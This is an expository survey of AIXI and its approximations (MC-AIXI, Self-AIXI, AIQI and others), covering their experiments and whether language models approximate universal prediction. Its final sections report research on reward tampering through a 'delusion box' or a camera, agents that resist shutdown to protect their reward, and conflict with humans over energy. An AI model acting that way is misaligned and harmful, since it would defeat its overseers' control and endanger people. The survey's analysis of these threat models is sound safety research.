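The number of cycles the agent needed to learn is less impressive. Kuhn Poker took five million hands, which would take a person playing one hand every ten seconds, day and night, about a year and a half. The best possible profit against this opponent is only 1/18 of a chip per hand, while each hand wins or loses at least one chip, so it takes very many hands to tell a good strategy from a slightly worse one. In their shorter conference paper, Veness and colleagues still considered the poker result their most impressive, because the agent learned to play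 nearly optimally without knowing the rules or the opponent's strategy.

The same paper reports that the main difficulty in TicTacToe was learning not to make illegal moves. A person needs to learn only once that occupied squares are off limits, but the agent, because it uses suffix trees, has to learn this separately for many board positions.

These results show that one program can learn several small tasks without being given their rules. It learned each one from scratch, with settings its designers had tuned to that task. The tests didn't measure whether experience with one task helps with another.

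### Comparison with other agents

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two earlier agents for unfamiliar environments. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, sorts histories into a small number of states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts percepts with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on every task where they could be compared.

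U-Tree also did well on most tasks, but testing for splits made it so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than the other two. It could not play TicTacToe in a reasonable time because it had to go through every possible percept in each cycle, and the board alone has 19,683 possible observations.

The comparison with U-Tree depends partly on how well Veness and colleagues implemented that algorithm. No public version existed, so they wrote their own and made many design decisions themselves, though they tuned it for each task. They also checked that their version of Active-LZ reproduced its published results.

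*Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) compared MC-AIXI with ΦMDP, an agent that searches for a single good way of sorting histories into states instead of averaging over all of them. ΦMDP did about as well as MC-AIXI on tasks that need only a short memory. It found the best policy on the 4×4 Grid after 5,000 random actions, using 34 states, and matched MC-AIXI's rewards in Tiger from 10,000 cycles onward. ΦMDP used the same settings for all of these tasks, so doing well on them requires neither a Bayesian mixture nor task-specific settings.

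### How much did the tree search help?

To see what ρUCT contributed, Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler planner that builds no tree. For each possible first action, this planner simulates many futures in which later actions are random, and then picks the action with the highest average reward. It used the same learned model, horizon and number of simulations.

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner scored −0.97. An agent that stayed in its chair and listened forever would score −1, so the simpler planner probably did little else. It evaluates standing up by simulating random actions afterwards, and a random choice of door is worth (30 − 100)/2 = −35 on average, even if the agent already knows where the tiger is, so standing up looks like a mistake. Tree search learns during the simulations to choose the better door, so it can find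 that standing up is worthwhile.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, tree search had a smaller advantage, scoring 0.25 against 0.20. Planning helps here because the best strategy involves losing to rock on purpose to win the next round. On the other six tasks, the scores differed by 0.03 or less.

Veness and colleagues attribute this to their "modest set of test domains", where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. That seems right, so most of these results are evidence for CTW rather than for ρUCT.

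Tiger needed 25,000 simulations per move, while 1,000 were enough for good performance on most tasks. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* attributes this to the game's significant planning component, which requires more search. This fits Extended Tiger, but in ordinary Tiger a simpler planner did just as well with the same number of simulations. The large penalty may be a better explanation. Many simulated futures run into the tiger and lose 100 points, and the search needs thousands of samples before these losses average out enough to reveal smaller differences between the possible first actions.

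### Pac-Man

The Pac-Man game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and Veness and colleagues note that planning would be difficult even for an agent that knew the rules. The maze is 17 by 17 cells, and about half of the empty cells contain food. Four ghosts wander at random until they come within five cells of Pac-Man, then chase it briefly.

The agent receives 16 bits of observation in each cycle. Four bits indicate the walls around it, four indicate whether a ghost is in sight in each direction, and four do the same for food. Three indicate whether there is food within two, three or four cells, and the last indicates whether a power pill is active. The agent loses 1 point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught by a ghost. It gains 10 points for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze.

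MC-AIXI learned with 500 simulations per move, and Veness and colleagues tested it at different stages of learning with up to 5,000. Its score improved with both more experience and more search.

Monte Carlo AIXI's developers watched it play Pac-Man and concluded that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. Its behaviour sometimes became erratic in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. This is to be expected, because it planned only four steps ahead and every future it simulated there would earn about the same reward.

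"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" says the main thing the agent had not learned in Pac-Man was to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It is unclear how much this would have helped, because the paper's list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost.

After about 250,000 cycles, MC-AIXI averaged between 1 and 1.5 points per move in this game. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close MC-AIXI came to it. For comparison, a player that always moved into new cells and met no ghosts would find food on about every second move and average about 4 points per move, not counting the bonus for clearing the maze.

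The game may also be easier than its number of states suggests. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) tested a controller with no memory on what it describes as a replica of the game. This controller treats the current observation as the complete state of the game. After about 50,000 moves, it averaged −0.2 per move, while MC-AIXI averaged between −1 and 1 after a similar number, depending on its settings. The two agents maximised slightly different quantities, so the comparison is rough. The paper concludes that the game is not strongly partially observable, because the agent can see most of the rewards within its reach.

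The same paper also tests a harder version of the game, in which the agent can't sense the direction of food and the maze has only seven pieces of food. There, an agent that built a model from its history did better than the controller without memory. MC-AIXI's score on the original game is weak evidence that it can cope with hidden information, because an agent could play that game reasonably well without remembering anything.

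### Limitations and prospects for scaling

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. One is the narrow class of models, which prevents the agent from handling real-world images and audio. A context of 96 bits holds only 12 pixels of an ordinary greyscale picture. The other is that the agent has to be forced to explore. It still played well in these tests, but they think harder problems may need a better way to explore.

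Veness and his colleagues were still optimistic that the agent would scale, partly because its Pac-Man score kept improving. They had also begun to improve the search. In one experiment, they replaced the random actions at the end of each simulation with actions predicted from the search's own earlier choices, which significantly improved performance in the Cheese Maze. A prototype that divided the search among four to eight processor cores also gave promising results.

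"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" proposes that the agent's model predict units larger than single bits, such as whole numbers, characters or pixels. It also points out that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture, so a designer can add new kinds of models without giving up the Bayesian method.

The experiments in "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" give more support to its optimistic claims about search than to those about learning. More processors allow more simulations, but they don't reduce the experience the agent needs to fill a very large suffix tree. The paper's proposals for better models had not yet been tested.

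A programmer who had implemented MC-AIXI described similar obstacles in an online forum comment. In their experience, CTW prioritizes the most recent bits and connects events only weakly when a lot of noise separates them. The search also works poorly with large numbers of actions because it tries each one at least once. For example, a robot with eight joints and ten positions for each has 10⁸ possible actions, so 500 simulations would leave nearly all of them untried. The programmer suggested grouping actions into larger units, and thought both problems were technical ones that a better predictor might solve. This is one person's informal account, but the point about CTW agrees with the limitation that Veness and colleagues describe. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) reports that much of the later work focused on this limitation by extending the mixture to larger classes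 of models.

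## Do later agents and language models come closer to AIXI?

Since 2011, researchers have tried to bring MC-AIXI closer to AIXI by giving it larger classes of models. Others have designed agents that predict the results of their own behaviour instead of searching through possible futures. A bolder claim is that large language models, which learn to predict text, may already be limited versions of Solomonoff's universal predictor, even though nobody designed them with AIXI in mind.

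### Better questions about the history

Veness and colleagues had suggested letting MC-AIXI's context trees branch on yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of on the most recent bits. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built Φ-AIXI-CTW, an agent that does this. Its designers use a formal logic to write questions about things such as the infection rate in part of a population or how often the agent has recently taken a certain action.

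The trees cannot handle too many questions, so the agent first selects a few. It repeatedly draws a small random set of questions and checks which ones help identify situations where a particular reward is likely. It keeps the questions that pass most of these checks. These questions sort all histories into a fairly small number of states. The agent then learns with CTW and plans with ρUCT.

On four small tasks, including Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and a similar method. The larger test simulated an epidemic among 1,133 people, using a real email network as their contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity. That makes more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possible states, compared with about 10⁶⁰ in Pac-Man. The agent sees only test results. At each step it can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population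 or quarantine some share of it. It loses points for each positive test and each intervention, and earns 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

The agent started from 1,489 candidate questions and learned plausible policies on a 12-core machine. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people at almost every step and ended the epidemic quickly. When they were stronger, it vaccinated at almost every step and quarantined only occasionally. But it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice achieves nothing. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information in their questions, and say the agent's behaviour was not optimal, except perhaps with the weak vaccines. When they selected the questions with a standard statistical method instead, the agent's rewards did not improve. Its success therefore depended on having the right questions, which AIXI would have to discover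 for itself.

### Models that arrive later

More data cannot correct an error that every model in the mixture shares. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* therefore describes DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that accepts new models from a human operator while it runs.

The agent reweights its models by Bayes' rule, according to how well each one predicts the rewards. A new model has no record, so the agent gives it the weight it would have if it had predicted the past as well as the whole mixture did. Suppose the mixture gave the rewards so far a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, while its best model gave them 2⁻⁴⁸ and its worst 2⁻⁷⁰. The new model starts with a quarter of the best model's weight and about a million times the worst model's, so it can quickly come to dominate the mixture if it predicts well. A version of the agent that gave each new model the weight of the model it replaced learned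 more slowly.

No human took part in the experiments. Every 4,000 steps, a program replaced the model with the lowest weight. The share of the new model's questions drawn from a list of informative ones started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each replacement. The agent did far better than U-Tree on the same epidemic and on a taxi game, which the researchers had shrunk from 5 by 5 cells to 2 by 5. In Rock-Paper-Scissors it was less stable than U-Tree, though it eventually played optimally.

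The paper proves that the agent's estimates of future reward approach those of the best models it receives. This guarantee is of little use if nobody supplies a good model, and the paper acknowledges that the approach puts "a huge burden of learning" on the human expert. Both papers call their agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date. That is fair as a description of the range of models, but people who understand the problem have to supply many of those models.

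### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call this wasteful because each new observation forces the agent to discard its earlier planning. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind, waste less because they train a neural network to predict the moves that their own search selects. The paper's own agent, Self-AIXI, takes this idea further and drops the search.

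Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, ξ, and adds a mixture over policies, ζ, which predicts the agent's own actions. It updates ξ after each percept and ζ after each action, both by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected reward from taking action a after history h and then following policy π in environment ν, and ω and w are the current weights of the policies and environments. The formula contains a maximum only for the present action, whereas AIXI's equation has one for every step up to the horizon. Self-AIXI assumes that it will go on acting as ζ predicts, and it improves on that by one step.

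A small game shows how these improvements add up. If the agent's first move is A, the round ends with a reward of 0.4. If it is B, the agent then chooses between C, which gives a reward of 1, and D, which gives 0. The agent knows the rules and counts only rewards from the current round, but ζ initially assigns C and D equal probability. The estimated value of B is therefore 0.5, which is more than A's 0.4, so the agent plays B. It then compares C and D directly and picks C. After a few rounds, ζ predicts C with high probability, and the estimated value of B rises towards 1 without the agent planning two moves ahead.

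If the reward for A is raised to 0.6, the agent plays A, because B still looks worth 0.5. It never gets to choose between C and D, so it never learns that it would choose C and may keep playing A forever. AIXI would play B in the first round, because expectimax calculates B's value using the better of the two second moves.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, under a condition that excludes this kind of failure. Roughly, the self-model's shortfall from the best policy must not be much larger after actions the agent avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. The proof also requires the policy mixture to include Self-AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that the original paper never constructs such a mixture,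 and provides one for agents with access to an oracle.

Kim and Lee later removed the unproven condition by making Self-AIXI take a random action now and then. In the small game, the agent then occasionally plays B by chance, sees itself choose C, and switches to B. But because it never stops taking random actions, its value only comes within a margin of the best possible.

Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation of Self-AIXI that uses CTW for prediction. It beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three small environments and matched it in two others. They still list both Self-AIXI and AIXI as impractical. They list MuZero, the successful program that inspired the theory, as practical but lacking Bayes-optimality, which is the property the theory is about.

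*A Model-Free Universal AI*, the paper by Kim and Lee, goes on to remove the model of the environment as well.

### AIQI: predicting returns

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts only its return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. For each available action, it computes a probability for every possible return z, with returns rounded to a fixed number of levels, and takes the average:

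$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z}z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

Here ψ is a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability τ it takes a random one. It does not simulate future percepts.

Returns arrive late. If H is 12, the agent learns the return for cycle 1 only after cycle 12, so it cannot use that return to make its prediction in cycle 2. AIQI solves this with several predictors that take turns. With 12 of them, one predictor handles cycles 1, 13, 25 and so on, and it has the complete return from each turn before its next one.

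Under the theorem, in every environment of the class, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided its settings are strict enough. Suppose each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent then meets Kim and Lee's conditions if it acts randomly once in 1,000 steps, rounds returns to 1,000 levels, looks 66 steps ahead and uses 104 predictors. The random actions keep producing evidence about alternative actions, so the predictions become accurate for those too. The theorem does not limit how long this takes.

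AIQI's mixture is assumed to include a correct description of AIQI's own returns, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This assumption is circular because the returns depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. AIQI with such an oracle is no easier to run than AIXI.

Giving up the environment model makes it harder to learn from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with roughly the following game. A player who presses the right button ten times in a row earns 1, a player who starts with any other button earns 0.2, and a player who starts with the right button but later presses a wrong one earns 0. Suppose AIQI's history comes from a player who completes only one in ten of the sequences that start correctly. Starting with the right button earned that player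 0.1 on average, which is less than 0.2, so AIQI starts with another button. An agent that models the environment can use the same history to learn that ten correct presses earn 1, and can plan to make them.

Kim and Lee built a version of AIQI that uses CTW to predict returns and compared it with MC-AIXI on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three. But they gave MC-AIXI only 200 simulations per move in Rock-Paper-Scissors and 40 in the grid, while Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000 and 500 for near-optimal play. They also stopped it after 10,000 cycles, although it had originally taken five million to learn poker. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with far more computation, so the results favour AIQI only when computing time is short. Their version of AIQI also used fewer predictors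 than the theorem requires.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

Solomonoff's predictor considers every program again for each new sequence. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tried to do this work in advance by training neural networks to imitate the predictor. They ran randomly generated programs and trained networks to predict each output symbol from those before it. After training, a network's parameters are fixed, and it must infer the pattern in a new sequence from that sequence alone.

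The method depends on how often each output occurs in the training data. If coin flips determine the bits of each program, programs appear in proportion to their weights in the universal prior. Training penalises a network by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A network has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 800 of the 1,000 training sequences that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, the best prediction after 0101 is an 80% chance of a 0. With unlimited training data from unlimited programs, the best possible network would be Solomonoff's predictor.

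Some programs are too long to use in practice and others never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues cap the programs' length, running time and output. They prove that the data approach the universal prior as the caps increase. Because most random programs do nothing interesting, they draw programs from a different distribution, which yields 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal, though it corresponds to a different universal machine. Choosing the training data therefore amounts to choosing the machine, and the choice of machine determines how well AIXI acts.

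None of this guarantees that a real network gets close to the ideal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and admit that the conclusion follows from them almost by definition.

The experiments used several kinds of network, including transformers (the kind behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older kind that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). Larger networks predicted better. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did well on other prediction tasks, which suggests that they learned some reusable strategies.

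The clearest comparison with an ideal used data generated by random suffix trees, for which CTW computes the best possible predictions. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched CTW. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers had more difficulty, so the transformers had not learned a method that works at any length. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, so the networks' predictions for the outputs of random programs cannot be checked in the same way. The networks have therefore been shown to match a Bayesian ideal only on the class of models that MC-AIXI already used.

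### Are language models approximately universal?

Developers built today's strongest AI systems by training large neural networks to predict text and then training them further, often with reinforcement learning, rather than by approximating AIXI. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless argue that this approach resembles a resource-limited version of universal AI. Training on log loss is a form of data compression, which connects it to Solomonoff's theory, and developers can add search or reinforcement learning to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues caution that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI and that their argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

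The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, a suitable code can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Log loss adds up these same quantities, so a model with a lower loss on a text can compress it into fewer bits.

A language model and Solomonoff's predictor are thus judged by the same measure. But so is a KT estimator, which merely counts zeros and ones, so sharing this objective is little evidence that a model comes close to the ideal. The best possible result also depends on the training data. By the reasoning in *Learning Universal Predictors*, a perfect network would reproduce the universal prior if trained on random programs, but the statistics of human writing if trained on human writing. It is plausible that predicting human writing well requires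 very general methods, because it describes a great many processes, but the experiments with random programs don't test this.

Reinforcement learning moves a language model further from this objective, since it rewards outputs for succeeding at a task rather than for predicting text. It adjusts the network towards behaviour that earned reward on tasks the developers chose, whereas AIXI plans by calculating the best action afresh in every cycle. A trained network might do a similar calculation internally, but training does not guarantee it.

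Similar behaviour on some data, such as the match with CTW, is better evidence of closeness to AIXI than a shared objective is, but it covers only the kind of data tested. A universal predictor is supposed to cope with sequences unlike any it has seen, and average performance on familiar data is weak evidence of how well it would do so.

The theorems are even harder to apply to language models. Suppose a network needs 0.01 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the true source. Over a million symbols, the excess is 10,000 bits, and it keeps growing. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total excess for Solomonoff's predictor would be at most about 1,000 bits, even over infinitely many symbols. That limit requires exact Bayesian updating and a mixture that includes the true source, and nobody has shown that a language model meets either condition.

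*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Tom Sterkenburg, who concluded that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. Legg's argument about simple predictors implies a similar limit for trained networks. A program can run any trained network and print the opposite of each prediction, so no such network can be guaranteed to predict all computable data well. The program has to contain the network or a recipe for training it, so anyone is unlikely to encounter its output by accident.

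A computable predictor can still have guarantees for a smaller class of data sources, as CTW does. A language model can predict far more kinds of data than CTW but has no such guarantees.

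## What dangers have been derived for AIXI-like agents?

AIXI's reward is a number in its percepts, and nothing else in its equation represents what anybody wants. Several researchers have worked out what follows if the agent can influence that number in ways its designer did not intend. In his 2005 book, Hutter remarked that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not just AIXI. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the stronger claim that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

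Reward tampering means gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Older texts call it wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains.

Most of these arguments combine premises about the agent's intelligence with premises about its goal. Separating the two helps because progress in AI tends to make the premises about intelligence true, but a designer may be able to choose a different goal.

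### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Every percept passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that determines how the box alters the percepts. At first the box leaves them unchanged. It represents any way for the agent to tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

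They compared four agents that plan like AIXI and learn in the same way. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in each percept | sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | shows itself the observations that count as success |
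| Prediction-seeking | predicting the next percept correctly | makes its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | does not use it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

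$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

A patient agent would try the box much sooner. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box loses one step's reward. An agent that gives the box only a 1% chance of existing would still gain on average by trying it if more than 891 steps remain. Tampering is like button B in the two-button example, so an AIXI that already receives the maximum reward, or has an unfavourable prior, might never try it.

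The goal-seeking agent also tampers, even though it receives no rewards. Its utility halves with each step it needs to succeed. If one fake observation would satisfy its goal and the real task takes ten steps, it uses the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1/512. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing more about the world from percepts it wrote.

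Since the four agents are equally intelligent, this comparison shows that the problem lies in the goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This conclusion concerns whether the agent does what it was designed to do, not whether it is harmless. An agent that seeks surprising observations has no reason to spare something if it could learn by taking it apart. They also present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment.

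An agent that only fed itself reward would be useless but not obviously dangerous. But Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can change its reward without changing its observations, so it still sees the world and reasons about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. An agent with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code remains intact. If it knows its environment, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. People who might switch it off or repair it are a threat to its survival, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

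The closest thing to a demonstration of reward tampering is in AIXIjs, a collection of small browser simulations of AIXI-like agents that John Aslanides released in 2017. In one of them, a square on a grid lets the agent replace its reward with a very large number, and the agent goes there instead of collecting the intended reward. The setup is highly contrived because the programmer put the shortcut into the grid. The simulation confirms that the planner will take a shortcut its model contains, but it gives no evidence that an agent would discover one in its own hardware.

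Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) reached a similar conclusion from a premise about the agent's goal alone. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Value learning*, a plain reinforcement learner maximises particular rewards, which can diverge from what people value. Choosing the rewards more carefully may delay the divergence, but the agent's goal is still the reward, so Dewey proposed a different kind of goal.

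### Does reward follow the task or the signal?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out for itself. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives a shorter version for general readers.

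The argument starts by assuming that we can measure what we want. Suppose a magic box displays an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. An agent that maximised the number on the box would improve the world.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models gave every reward the same probability. If the proximal model takes 10 more bits to describe, the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1 and are the same after a million rewards.

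The agent can distinguish the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because it comes from the camera. This rules out the distal model, and from then on the agent maximises the number the camera records.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's prior and horizon. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step and loses one step's reward by testing if the distal model is true. If the proximal model is true, a paper with a 1 on it will give the agent the maximum reward of 1 on every step. If the proximal model is d bits longer than the distal one, the test is worthwhile when more than 1.5 × 2ᵈ steps remain. At 10 bits, that is 1,536 steps. At 50 bits, it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ steps, or more than 50 million years at one step per second.

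Cohen lists six assumptions. The table gives each one with what it concerns and a case in which it could fail:

| Assumption | Concerns | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | intelligence | A narrow task may require no such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | intelligence | A designer can deliberately build an agent that doesn't, as Cohen has done |
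| It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | the prior | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any model with a computer in it |
| Testing the two models is cheap | the world and the goal's horizon | A test costs too much if only the next few rewards count |
| Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward | the world | A sealed room might leave it no such action |
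| An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win | intelligence | Other advanced systems might defend people |

The argument also assumes that the agent maximises its total reward over a long time, which is part of the definition of a reinforcement learner. AIXI meets this assumption by definition if its horizon is long, and it also meets the requirement of rational planning. The third assumption is less certain to hold, because AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine.

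Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for chess, where the proximal model has to include planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. An agent would never bother to test that model. But an agent that does economically useful work in the physical world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so adding the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera takes few extra bits. This is plausible for AIXI, though nobody has measured the difference in bits for a realistic task.

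One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen replied that everything would still fit an only slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He said that many such tricks together might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and that he would like people to study whether this could work.

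Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has raised another objection, arguing that trained systems do not pursue reward. Training uses reward to select behaviour, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs need not know or care about the breeder's criteria. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must learn a series of new video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. Turner's objection does not apply to AIXI, whose equation explicitly maximises reward, but it matters for whether the result transfers to trained networks.

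Humans look like a counterexample, since evolution selected us for reproduction and most of us don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Cohen thinks this is because evolution is slow and selects only on lives actually lived. A training algorithm can use a model of the world to test behaviour in imagined situations, so it could correct a mismatch, such as the one sperm banks created, before it did much harm.

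### From tampering to conflict over resources

An agent that has control of the camera will keep reducing the chance of losing that control, because it maximises expected reward over its whole future. Cohen gives the example of raising the probability of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no other use for the energy required.

An article in The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera that reads the agent's reward. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy. People need some of that energy to grow food, and if the agent can outcompete them and take all of it, none will be left for their survival.

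This step assumes the agent has no reason to leave anything for us. It would fail if the agent discounted the future strongly, because an agent that counts only the next hour gains nothing from a takeover that lasts for years. It would also fail if the agent treated energy use as a penalty, but a penalty built into the reward signal would disappear once the agent controlled that signal.

The podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't change its own memory so that its reward is always 1, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed that it might, but said it would still have to stop people from switching it off. He also doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would cause a smaller disaster first, because people would shut down an agent that visibly tampered. Tampering too early is therefore a poor way to maximise long-term reward. But an agent too weak to foresee the shutdown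 might tamper anyway and give its designers a warning.

An agent that believed the distal model might also seek power, to make sure things go well. In the magic-box case this would be harmless by assumption, because only a better world would raise the number on the box. The tampering step therefore determines what the agent uses its power for.

Cohen also considers whether other advanced agents could protect us. If they maximise reward in the same way, the most capable one could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could jointly defend both their reward signals and leave people out. A designer might instead reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen expects that arrangement to collapse as soon as either gains an advantage. This reasoning is informal, and it assumes that every protector is a long-term reward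 maximiser that would switch sides for more reward.

The argument is valuable mainly because its premises are explicit. In Cohen's words, it pushes uncertainty about the future "into the assumptions". For AIXI with a long horizon, the most doubtful assumptions are that its prior gives the proximal model enough weight and that its actions can give it lasting control. Making AIXI smarter does not settle either assumption, because neither is about intelligence.

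### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a probability rule a semimeasure. If one percept has a probability of 0.5 and the only other has 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. Without another percept, the agent has no complete history from which to choose an action, so it never acts again.

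"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for an agent maximising reward, death in the sense of receiving no further percepts is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The zero follows from adding up only the rewards that arrive, as in Leike and Hutter's revised definition of AIXI, so nobody has to write it into the agent's goal.

Because death is equivalent to zero reward, shifting every reward by the same amount can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can continue for ten steps with a reward of 0.5 each, or take an action that kills it at once. Continuing is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

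Ordinarily, adding a constant to all rewards makes no difference, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. But here, a policy that leads to early death avoids the later subtractions. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. They prove that the agent avoids death if rewards can't be negative and some other action is worth more than 0, and seeks death if all rewards are negative. This result depends on the rewards used to encode the goal, and requires only enough intelligence to recognise which action is fatal.

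As AIXI learns about its environment, it comes to believe that it is safe from death. Suppose each cycle carries a 10% risk of death. Each time AIXI survives, it multiplies the odds of this environment, relative to an identical one that never kills, by 0.9. After 50 cycles the odds have fallen by a factor of almost 200, although the risk in the next cycle is still 10%. AIXI can never observe its own death, the one event that would correct its belief. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of dying on the path it follows goes to zero. It may still believe that other actions would be fatal, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided.

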